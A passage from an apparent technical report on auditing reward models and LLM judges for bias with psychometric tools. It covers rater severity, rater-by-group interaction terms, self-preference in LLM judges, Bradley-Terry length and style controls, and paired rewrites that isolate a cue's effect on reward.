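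Severity affects results when a developer applies a fixed cut-off. Suppose a data filter keeps responses with a reward above 0, and the rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The filter keeps 63% of responses. If a new version of the reward model is 1 point harsher but otherwise identical, the filter keeps 37%. The developer can avoid this change by keeping a fixed share of responses, or by rescoring a fixed set of responses with the new version and resetting the cut-off.

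Severity can also matter when developers combine several reward models. If different models score different responses, those sent to a harsh model are at a disadvantage. If every model scores every response and the developer averages the rewards, severity lowers all the averages equally and the ranking stays the same. Taking the lowest reward, a cautious way to combine models, is different. In this example model B is 2 points harsher than model A:

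| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from A | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Reward from B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Lowest reward | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reward from B, corrected for severity | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Lowest reward after correction | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Without the correction, B always supplies the lowest reward and A has no influence. With it, response 2 wins instead of response 1.

Severity cancels when one reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, so a low severity is not evidence of bias towards any cue. However, a bias towards a cue can distort the severity estimate. If a reward model adds 0.6 logits to long responses and 80% of the audited responses are long, its average rises by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 logits, and it will look that much more lenient than models without the bonus. If 20% of the responses were long, it would look only 0.12 logits more lenient.

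## Testing whether a scorer's severity depends on a cue or group

Rater models usually assume that a scorer is equally severe towards every response, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic. A scorer whose severity changes with a group or condition shows differential rater functioning. In an audit, the condition is usually a cue, such as markdown.

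Fit statistics can fail to show that a rater is more severe toward one group. *Differential Rater Functioning* (Engelhard, 2008) describes a human rater who marked essays for a US exam in English literature. The rater's infit and outfit were both 1.1, which is unremarkable. But nine essays by male students averaged 5.33 where the model predicted 4.56, and 23 essays by female students averaged 4.83 where it predicted 5.13. The difference in severity was significant (z = 2.39). Only 13 of the 23 female students scored lower than the model predicted, so the average does not describe every essay.

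### The rater-by-group term

To allow for such differences, the auditor adds one term to the many-facet Rasch model:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = qₙ − δᵢ − sⱼ − uⱼₕ − τₖ

The new term, uⱼₕ, is the extra severity of scorer j in condition h. The condition can be a format, a dialect, or the group that a text is about.

Suppose a scorer has a severity of 0.2 on plain text and −0.4 on markdown. The interaction between scorer and format is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6 logits. Since e^0.6 = 1.82, markdown multiplies the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring categories by 1.82, which raises a 50% chance to 65% and a 90% chance to 94%. On the scale from 0 to 3 in the earlier example, a response of quality 1 would average 1.98 points in plain text and 2.29 in markdown.

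Software may report the same result as two departures from the scorer's overall severity. If half the responses use markdown, the overall severity is about −0.1 and the two terms are +0.3 and −0.3. If 80% use markdown, the overall severity is about −0.28 and the terms are +0.48 and −0.12. The difference between the two terms is 0.6 in both cases, so it is the figure to report.

### Two ways to estimate it

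*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) explains both methods. In the first, the auditor splits the ratings by condition, fits a model to each part with the same criterion difficulties, and subtracts one severity from the other. If the two parts contain different responses, each fit still has its own zero point, so the auditor must also hold fixed either the response qualities or the severity of a scorer known to treat both conditions alike.

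The second method fits one joint model with an interaction term for each combination of scorer and condition. The manual page Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* explains how the FACETS program does this. It first estimates quality, difficulty, severity and the thresholds, then holds them fixed. Next it adds up the residuals, the actual ratings minus the predicted ones, for each combination. The size of the interaction is roughly

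(sum of residuals) / (sum of the variances the model predicts)

Suppose a judge gives yes/no ratings to 1,000 markdown responses, each with a predicted 50% chance of a yes. The predicted total is 500 yes ratings, but the judge gives 574. Each rating has a predicted variance of 0.25, for a total of 250, so the judge is an estimated 74/250, or about 0.3, logits more lenient on markdown responses than overall.

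Separate fits are easy to interpret with two conditions, but the joint model is more practical with a dozen groups. The joint model's second step treats the first-step estimates as exact, so the standard errors are slightly too small.

### Significance and many tests

The Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error. For two separately estimated severities,

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

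With 100 yes/no ratings in each condition, each with about a 50% chance of a yes, each severity estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. The markdown example then gives z = 0.6/0.28 = 2.1, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

A sample just large enough for one test is too small for twenty. The Council of Europe guide advises people examining raters to use either the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For twenty tests, the Bonferroni level is 0.25%, which requires a z of 3.02 and about 200 ratings per condition. The number of tests grows quickly because every scorer has a term for every condition. An auditor can also start with a joint chi-squared test of whether all the terms are zero.

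### The connection with differential item functioning

The rater-by-group term has the same form as the item-by-group term used to test for DIF. The Rasch analysis tool *autopsych* adds that term to its model, and replacing the item with a rater gives the equation above. *Table 14 is the pairwise bias report*, a page in Winsteps' FACETS manual, describes a single table of interactions that can show either item-by-group or rater-by-group bias, depending on the facets.

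For a single reward model and an outside measure of quality, the two tests estimate the same number. In the regression r = a + b·q + d·z, a markdown response gets d more than an equally good plain one, so the model's severity is d lower on markdown. The rater model becomes useful when there are several scorers, because it separates one that is lenient everywhere from one that is lenient only on markdown. For continuous rewards, the auditor can add the term to the linear model:

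r = m + qₙ − sⱼ − uⱼₕ + cⱼₚ + e

This term covers only uniform DIF. Non-uniform DIF would take a further term that lets uⱼₕ vary with quality.

Without an outside measure of quality, the rater model cannot detect a bias that all the scorers share. If every scorer adds 0.6 logits for markdown, the model will estimate that markdown responses are 0.6 logits better. Humphry and Montuoro, in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, show the equivalent limit for exams, where DIF that runs through a whole test leaves no residual at the test level.

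The German exam in the Council of Europe guide shows how this can affect a real analysis. Women's essays were rated 0.66 logits higher than men's, and none of the 18 raters had a significant gender term. The guide concludes that the women wrote better, partly because earlier research had found a small female advantage in writing. But the results would look the same if all 18 raters had favoured women equally. The raters could have identified the women, because each essay had the examinee's full name on it.

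An outside measure of response quality can itself be biased. *Detecting Rater Bias in Mixed-Format Assessments* found, in real and simulated data, that differential item functioning (DIF) in multiple-choice questions can affect measures of rater bias in the same exam, and that rater bias can affect measures of DIF. An auditor who uses a rubric to control for response quality should therefore test the rubric's criteria for DIF first.

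### Nine LLM judges on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol set the scale with human ratings. Their data came from a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. They fitted a Rasch model to the human ratings, held its comment scores and question difficulties fixed, and estimated only the severities and thresholds of nine LLM judges. On this scale, a more severe judge is less likely to rate a given comment as hateful.

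All nine judges were less severe than the median human. In a larger set of 33 language models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general measure of capability, so more capable models tended to rate comments as less hateful.

The researchers then let severity vary by question, and 30 of the 90 judge-by-question terms were significant. Every judge labelled comments as hate speech more often than its overall severity implied, but most labelled them as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide less often than it implied. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and LLM judges called it violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of the judges called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the judges interpret the most serious questions more literally. If so, these terms partly reflect a different understanding of the questions.

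To test question order, they estimated a separate severity for each order. Each judge rated 70 comments with the questions in the original order and again with most of them reversed. The reversal made most judges more severe, significantly so for the four least capable of the nine: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS, which would reduce a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful category to 43% and 35%, respectively.

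The order may not explain the whole change, because the original prompt included an example of dehumanising language that the reversed prompt left out. Other prompt changes also affected severity. When the judges answered one question at a time, MiniMax became 0.63 logits less severe, although the ranking of the judges stayed similar.

Sachdeva and Boudol used the joint model to test whether the judges' severity depended on the identity of the people a comment targeted. The judges rated 5,990 comments about 14 groups, which gave 126 terms (9 × 14), and 82 of these were significant.

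| Target of the comment | Judges' ratings, relative to the human scale and their own overall severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | More hateful, for all nine judges |
| Jewish people | More hateful, for most judges |
| Gay people | Less hateful, for most judges |
| Black people | Generally less hateful for the more capable judges, more hateful for the less capable ones |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms. The paper marks results as significant from p < 0.1 and reports no correction for multiple tests. At that level, chance would produce about 13 significant terms, far fewer than the 82 found, and the joint test was also highly significant (χ² = 2,723 with 135 degrees of freedom). Some individual terms may still be false positives. The tests also had between about 500 and 8,000 degrees of freedom each, so even a small term can be significant.

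A separate analysis, using a scale built from the judges' own ratings, found problems in how they used the answer options. The thresholds should rise from each category to the next. If two neighbouring thresholds are out of order, the category between them is not the most likely answer for any comment. The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no general order. The judges still agreed well on violence (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa), so high agreement does not show that a scale works. An auditor who finds disordered thresholds can merge the categories and refit the model before interpreting any interaction.

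### Bias in the human scale

Each of these terms is relative to the people who set the scale, as is a DIF result matched on human ratings. If those people share a bias, it shifts all nine judges' terms in the opposite direction. Such a shift could contribute to the result for Muslims, but it cannot explain why the judges split over comments about Black people. Differences between judges are therefore safer evidence than a pattern they all share.

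Sachdeva and colleagues found direct evidence that the human ratings in this collection depend on who gave them. They estimated separate severities for comments about Black and white people, using 4,276 annotators who had rated both. For the median Black annotator, the odds of a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Liberals and conservatives also differed. Most individual annotators' interaction terms were not significant, so the pattern is clearer for groups than for individuals.

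The comment scores that anchor the scale therefore depend partly on the mix of annotators. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the differences between annotators bias, because there is no correct rating to compare them with and people may recognise hatred of their own group more readily. In a reward model audit anchored on human ratings, a significant interaction between scorer and markdown could likewise come from the human raters.

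### When the scorer judges its own responses

The condition tested can also be the source of a response. In *Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment*, Khamboonruang (2023) had three teachers in Thailand mark essays by 42 students from their classes. The two less experienced teachers were more lenient towards their own students, and harsher towards each other's, than the statistical model predicted.

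Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested LLM judges for the same tendency. They used a linear regression instead of a Rasch model:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ·(human score) + γⱼ·(own response) + λ·(same family) + η + e

Here δⱼ is the judge's general leniency, and βⱼ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The terms in brackets after γⱼ and λ are 1 or 0, so the self-bias, γⱼ, applies only to the judge's own responses, and the family bias, λ, applies only to responses from other models in its family. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each quality being rated, and random error. If βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are 0, the judge gives a response with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.40 when a model from another family wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

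Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 responses on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people also rated each response. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured responses from models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

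The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. The self-bias was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The main results held when the researchers controlled for length, used an ordinal model, or replaced the human scores with those of judges from another family. They used 90% confidence intervals, so among nine judges with no self-bias, about one would still appear to have some.

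The method assumes that the human scores are unbiased. Even if they are, random error in them can make a real advantage in quality look like bias, as it can in a DIF test. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (an average alpha of 0.28).

A reward model doesn't normally write responses, so it has no self-bias in this sense. But developers usually build it from a language model, so an auditor could use the family term to test whether the reward model favours responses from related models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that their regression can measure other biases if there is a suitable reference score and there are responses without the cue.

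### A reference made from the other judges

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) adapted the regression to avoid human ratings. They tested whether judges favour responses from their own type of model, comparing three autoregressive models, which write one token after another, with three diffusion models, which produce text by refining whole blocks of tokens. Each model answered 150 prompts and rated all 900 answers from 1 to 10. For each judge, they used the average score from the other five as the measure of an answer's quality, so the results show bias only relative to those five.

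| Judge | Type | Bias towards own answers | Bias towards other answers of its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury-2 | Diffusion | +0.27 (0.11) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| LLaDA-2.1-flash | Diffusion | +0.12 (0.16) | +0.01 (0.11) |
| DiffusionGemma | Diffusion | +0.54 (0.10) | −0.46 (0.11) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Autoregressive | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.21 (0.08) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Autoregressive | +0.49 (0.13) | −0.03 (0.09) |
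| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Autoregressive | +0.82 (0.12) | +0.09 (0.09) |
| All six together | – | +0.38 (0.05) | −0.07 (0.04) |

The numbers are points on the 10-point scale, with standard errors in brackets. Self-bias was significant for four judges and for the panel as a whole. Only DiffusionGemma and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a significant model-type bias, and both gave their own type lower scores. The combined estimate was not quite significant (p = 0.054).

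The choice of reference probably exaggerates the estimated self-bias. The five reference scores include the answering model's score for itself when a judge rates another model's answer, but not when the judge rates its own. If every judge added the same bonus γ to its own answers and βⱼ were 1, the regression estimate would be γ + γ/5. A true bonus of 0.32 would then produce the combined estimate of 0.38.

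The results for model type are harder to interpret, because each judge rated only two other models of its own type. DiffusionGemma's −0.46 could come from low scores for one of them. Its developers also made it by retraining Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a model of the other type. If DiffusionGemma scored that model's answers too generously, it would appear to mark down its own type. But the same bias in Gemma-4-26B-A4B would make its estimate negative too, and that estimate was +0.09. Casu and colleagues say that separating the effects of family and type will require a panel in which several families have models of both types.

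## Working from pairwise preferences

DIF tests and rater models need a rating for each response, but many datasets of human and LLM judgments record only which of two responses the scorer preferred. An auditor can test whether a cue predicts these preferences by adding the difference in the cue between the two responses to a Bradley-Terry model.

### From ratings to comparisons

Suppose a scorer gives independent yes/no ratings that follow a Rasch model. The log-odds of a yes are q₁ − s + d·z₁ for one response and q₂ − s + d·z₂ for another. As before, q is quality, s is severity, z marks responses with the cue, and d is the cue's effect. If exactly one of the two gets a yes, the odds that it is response 1 are

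e^(q₁ − s + d·z₁) / e^(q₂ − s + d·z₂)

Severity cancels, and taking logarithms gives

ln[P(1 beats 2) / P(2 beats 1)] = q₁ − q₂ + d(z₁ − z₂)

Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the formula behind a reward model's training loss. The coefficient d has the same meaning as uniform DIF.

The gap between a scalar reward model's scores for two responses shows which one it prefers and how strongly, so an auditor should regress that gap on the differences in quality and in the cue. This is the earlier within-prompt regression applied to pairs. Pairwise models are more useful for audit data that contain only choices, such as human preferences and LLM judges' verdicts. The published applications below all concern people or LLM judges.

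### Which terms one scorer can identify

A fuller model for an LLM judge is

ln[P(1 beats 2) / P(2 beats 1)] = q₁ − q₂ + κ + d(L₁ − L₂) + f(F₁ − F₂)

The judge sees response 1 first, and κ is the advantage of coming first. L is length, and F is 1 if the response comes from a model in the judge's family and 0 otherwise. If κ is 0.1, d is 0.2 per standard deviation of length and f is 0.4, a response that comes first, is one standard deviation longer and shares the judge's family has an advantage of 0.7 logits and would beat an equally good response from another family 67% of the time.

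When a single scorer judges every pair, its choices identify some of these terms but not others:

| Term | Can one scorer's choices identify it? |
|---|---|
| Quality | Differences only, and only between models that a chain of comparisons connects |
| Position | Yes, if each pair of models appears in both orders |
| Length | Only with an outside measure of quality or an assumption about it |
| Family affinity | No, without an outside measure of quality |

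The length effect d can't be estimated if every response has its own unknown quality, because adding 0.2·L to the quality of each response and subtracting 0.2 from d leaves every prediction the same. Leaderboards avoid this by estimating one quality per model, so the estimate of d comes from variation in the length of each model's responses. But d then includes any tendency for a model's longer responses to be better. An auditor who has quality ratings for each response can use them instead of estimating quality, which makes d the pairwise version of a DIF result.

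Family affinity has a similar problem, and estimating one quality per model does not solve it. F is the same for every response from a given model, so adding 0.4 to the quality of each model in the judge's family and subtracting 0.4 from f leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding a second judge from another family identifies only the sum of the two judges' affinities, through their disagreement. Separating the two affinities requires human ratings or a third judge with no ties to either family.

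Affinities also differ between judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten LLM judges scored selections made by language models, including their own. The other judges also gave high scores to selections by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, so part of the raw gap between self-scores and other scores reflected quality. When the analysis let the self effect (the difference in score when a judge rates its own selection) vary by judge, the average effect was not significant on any scoring dimension, but its standard deviation across judges was between 0.41 and 0.63, large compared with the average.

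### Length and style control

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare each model's responses with a baseline model's, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making its responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for responses of equal length. The correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

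The regression needs both long and short responses from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If one model always writes long responses, its corrected win rate is an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter responses.

Chatbot Arena added its own correction in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), controlling for length and markdown changed the ranking of models. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for emoji counts and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena cautions that this analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may correlate with better answers.

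Extra terms make the estimates less precise. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a Bradley-Terry model with cue and position terms on a simulated judge that had no bias. The model found 79% of the truly best items, compared with 86% for a model without those terms. An auditor should add a term only for a cue they have reason to suspect.

With several judges, the size of a coefficient also depends on how sharply each judge separates good responses from bad ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the quality difference by a separate scale for each judge. A length bonus of 0.4 logits offsets 0.2 units of quality for a judge with a scale of 2, but 0.8 units for a judge with a scale of 0.5. The paper also lets the scale vary with the length of the question, which is different from modeling a preference for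 long responses.

### Bias terms on MT-Bench

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimated position, length and family effects together from GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. They combined GPT-4's pairwise choices with its scores for single responses. The last column converts each estimate into the chance of beating an equally good response.

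| Advantage | Estimate in logits | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | 0.163 | 0.058 to 0.268 | 54% |
| Same family as the judge | 0.411 | Not given | 60% |
| Shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |

The length effect has the clearest support, although it may partly reflect real differences in quality. The printed interval for position includes zero, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that the judge favours the second response. The plus sign on the upper limit may be a misprint, because −0.076 would make the interval symmetrical around the estimate.

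The family estimate is the least certain. If GPT-4 was the only judge, its affinity for OpenAI's models cannot be separated from their real quality. The researchers used ridge regularisation, which favours small coefficients and produces an estimate even when the data do not determine one. It is unclear how many judges contributed, because the paper also reports that position effects varied across judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337. The direction of the correction is also puzzling, since removing a bonus for the judge's own family should lower the scores of models in that family, but they received the largest upward corrections.

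The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered roughly one pair of models in ten differently. Katoch and colleagues trace part of the change to the comparison schedule. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while Llama-13B appeared first more often, so a position effect would have helped one and hurt the other. Collecting more comparisons on the same schedule would not have removed that advantage.

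### Human votes in a French arena

People also respond to presentation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare anonymous responses from two models. The main formatting analysis covered 137,113 votes on 116 models. The estimated effect of bold text depended heavily on what else was in the Bradley-Terry model:

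| Terms in the model | Change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of bold text |
|---|---|
| Quality of each model, bold | +27.0% |
| Quality of each model, bold and four other formatting features | +19.0% |
| Quality of each model, formatting, length and language | +11.0% |
| Formatting, length and language only | +29.1% |

The last two rows use the 127,092 votes with complete language measurements. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Longer responses tend to have more bold text and lists, so the estimate for a cue tested alone includes effects it shares with the others. An auditor who tests length and markdown in separate models would count part of the same effect twice.

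Vocabulary variety, measured so that it hardly depends on length, had a steadier association with winning, at +16.8%. The average for length was +8.3%, but the figure was +44.6% among shorter responses and only +6.3% among longer ones, which supports using the logarithm of length.

Bold text also mattered more in comparisons between low-rated models (+20.3%) than between high-rated ones (+13.5%). This resembles non-uniform DIF, although the models' ratings came from the same votes. In the full model, the association with bold text was +15.8% when people voted after one question and +3.1% when they voted after several. Users chose whether to continue a conversation, so its length may not have caused the difference.

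The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. These changes did not clearly bring the ranking closer to other measures of capability. For the 38 models also scored on a broad capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the rank correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to chance.

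Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell from the votes whether presentation sways users or whether better models also format their answers better. They recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the formatting while keeping the content fixed.

### Comparing people and machines in one model

If people and an LLM judge compare the same kinds of pairs, an auditor can estimate how much of the judge's length preference people share. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, do this by giving each human or machine grader its own length coefficient:

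ln[P(1 beats 2) / P(2 beats 1)] = a + m + gⱼ + cⱼ·(L₁ − L₂)

Here a is the overall preference for the first-listed model, m is an adjustment for the particular pair of models, gⱼ is grader j's tendency to choose the first-listed model, and cⱼ is that grader's sensitivity to length. If cⱼ is 0.2 for a person and 0.5 for an LLM judge, they share a length preference of 0.2, and the judge has an additional preference of 0.3. These values don't show whether the shared part is a bias or a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

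Because each pair of models has its own term, the framework can also detect cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A Bradley-Terry model rules these out. The framework assumes that the graders' length coefficients come from a common distribution, which makes estimates from small samples more stable but also pulls them towards each other. With only one human grader and one judge, this pull could hide part of the difference between them. Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their example demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about real judges.

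Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate the difference directly. Their framework, Bridge, assumes that

Z = β·H + γ·X

where Z is the judge's preference in logits, H is the human preference, and X is the difference in a cue. To find Z, they estimate how likely the judge is to give each possible verdict, using either the probabilities of its output tokens or 50 sampled answers. They then fit a logistic model that predicts the human choices from Z and X.

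The coefficient γ contains only what people do not share. Suppose people's preference is H = q + m·X, where q is the difference in quality, and the judge's is Z = β·q + d·X. Substituting one into the other gives

γ = d − β·m

If β is 1, people add 0.5 logits for a long response, and the judge adds 0.3, then γ is −0.2. The judge rewards length, but in Bridge it appears to prefer brevity because it rewards length less than people do. A DIF test that matches on human ratings has the same limit.

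Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six LLM judges, using 2,780 rated responses from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. All six judges favoured shorter text than people did. The length coefficients ranged from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave more credit than people did for bold text and less for creative, engaging answers.

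These results appear to contradict length-controlled AlpacaEval, which treats a preference for long responses as a fault of the judge. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to AlpacaEval's focus on whole models instead of single responses. The results are compatible with the positive length effect on MT-Bench, which was not estimated relative to people, because a judge can prefer long responses but less strongly than people do.

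Random disagreement may also explain part of the negative coefficients. Bridge assumes that human preference and the listed cues determine Z completely, but a real judge also makes errors unrelated to any of them. Suppose a judge has no length bias, people prefer long responses by D = 0.5 logits on average, and only R = 70% of the variation in Z at a given length reflects human preference. In a linear version of the model, the estimate of γ would be

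−D·(1 − R)/R = −0.5 × 0.3/0.7 = −0.21

An erratic judge would therefore appear to dislike length. In both datasets, GPT-4.1 had the coefficient closest to zero. It is probably the strongest of the six judges, so this result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

The two controlled tests of Bridge are inconclusive. In one, the researchers subtracted a penalty of 1 for each cue from the judge's preferences and found that the cue's coefficient fell by exactly 1, which the model's algebra guarantees. In the other, they told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to responses with headers, but the coefficient for lists fell much more than the one for headers. The headers coefficient fell from −0.36 to −1.01, with a standard error of 0.71, while the lists coefficient fell from −0.17 to −3.06.

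Bridge would be simpler to apply to a reward model trained on preferences, because the difference between two rewards already gives Z. An auditor could run a logistic regression of human choices on the reward difference and the length difference. If the coefficients were 0.8 and −0.4, β would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 and γ would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The reward model would then add 0.5 logits per unit of length beyond what people's preferences explain.

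Psychometricians are also developing DIF tests for forced-choice questionnaires, in which people choose between statements instead of rating each one. Montoya (2024), in *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments*, recommends a plan for simulating tests based on Thurstonian models, which treat each choice as a comparison between two hidden preferences. The simulation will examine what happens when some anchors are biased, but it covers only uniform DIF. The peer reviews also discuss the difference between DIF in a single statement and DIF in a comparison. In an audit of scorers, the first would be a bonus that every long response receives, and the second would be a bonus that a long response receives only when compared with a short one.

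### What relative data cannot show

A choice between two responses cannot show that both are bad. If one pair has qualities of 3 and 2 and another has −2 and −3, the Bradley-Terry model gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen in both pairs. Katoch and colleagues address this by fitting choices and absolute scores together, so that the scores determine the overall level of quality. Some comparison data contain a little information about this level, but analysts can easily discard it. Voters in Chatbot Arena could mark a tie as good or bad, but Maia Polo and colleagues merged the two kinds of tie.

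Relative measurement can also create apparent bias. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes a hypothetical questionnaire that measures height and includes the statement "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman 5.8 feet tall may agree because she is tall for a woman, while a man of the same height may disagree because he is short for a man. The statement shows DIF between men and women of equal height, but none between those who are equally tall for their sex.

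In general, suppose the log-odds of agreeing depend on a person's position within their own group, (t − μ)/σ, where t is the trait, μ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If the slope is a and both groups have the same σ, two people with the same t but from different groups differ by

a(μ₂ − μ₁)/σ

The apparent bias is a real difference between the groups with its sign reversed. If the groups also differ in spread, the gap changes with t and looks like non-uniform DIF. An item can be free of both absolute and relative DIF only if the groups have the same average and spread.

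An auditor could mistake a fair reward model for a biased one by estimating quality from comparisons that never pair a long response with a short one. The long and short responses then have separate zero points. If long responses are 0.5 logits better on average and the auditor sets both averages to zero, a long response and a short one with the same estimate will differ by 0.5 logits in true quality. A fair model will score the long one higher and appear biased towards length. Comparing long responses with short ones would connect the two scales, but any preference for length among the people making the comparisons would affect the result.

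Pairwise preferences do not allow comparisons between groups when every response to a prompt shares the cue that defines the group, such as the language of the conversation. If a model writes worse answers in Welsh than in English, choices between two Welsh answers will not reveal it. Borsboom and colleagues describe the same problem in a survey of Americans and Japanese people who judge their own assertiveness against their compatriots'. The two groups could have similar scores even if one was more assertive. Their remedy is to include enough absolute items or a separate criterion. For the Welsh and English answers, that could be a set of questions with verifiable solutions.

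## Checking a flagged cue with controlled rewrites

A matched test can flag a cue that has no effect on the score, because responses with and without the cue can also differ in other ways. Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's score, but a bulleted list adds 0.6 logits. If 70% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones in each quality band contain a list, the test will show a length bias of (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.3 logits. An auditor can control for lists in the regression but can't name every feature that tends to come with length.

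An auditor can avoid this problem by changing the cue in a response, keeping the rest, and scoring both versions with the reward model. Testing organisations cannot do the same when they compare men and women, because nobody can sit the same exam once as a man and once as a woman. A reward model can score both versions independently because its only input is text and it has no memory of earlier responses. If the change leaves quality the same, the difference in reward is the effect of the cue, and the auditor needs no quality ratings to find it.

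A short program can strip out bold text. Changing length, tone or dialect usually takes a language model, which tends to change other things too.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for these side effects by rewriting each response twice. R(y) is the reward of response y, Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that has the cue, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it.

The simplest estimate, which they call naive, is the average reward of responses with the cue minus the average reward of those without. It mixes the effect of the cue with impact and with every other difference between the groups. The alternatives compare versions of the same response:

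| Method | Response has the cue | Response lacks the cue |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Two rewrites | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Suppose the cue adds d to the reward, and the rewriter's side effects, such as corrected spelling, add e. With one rewrite, the estimate is d − e for a response that had the cue and d + e for one that lacked it. These errors cancel on average only if the two groups are the same size and the side effects are equally large in both. With two rewrites, both texts have been rewritten, so e cancels and the estimate is d for every response.

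One example in the paper is a short answer about the advantages of solid-state drives, which the reward model ArmoRM scored at 0.134. GPT-4o lengthened the answer but also corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs", and the new version scored 0.174. GPT-4o then shortened that version, and the result scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 if the longer version is compared with the original, but 0.010 if it is compared with the second rewrite. Across the paper's eight randomly chosen examples of length rewrites, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are too few to measure ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how large the side effects of rewriting can be.

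The errors cancel under two assumptions:

- The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one.
- The side effects add the same amount to the reward whether or not the cue is present. This fails if, for example, the reward model penalises typos more heavily in long responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded rewards and randomly sampled responses, the average over many responses is unbiased. They say that the assumptions are sufficient conditions and that the proof shows only that the method can work.

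The method also gives separate estimates for responses that originally had the cue and those that lacked it, and the two can differ. For instance, lengthening a terse answer may raise its reward, while shortening a long one makes no difference.

### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, the researchers chose a cue with no real effect, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, then added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel.

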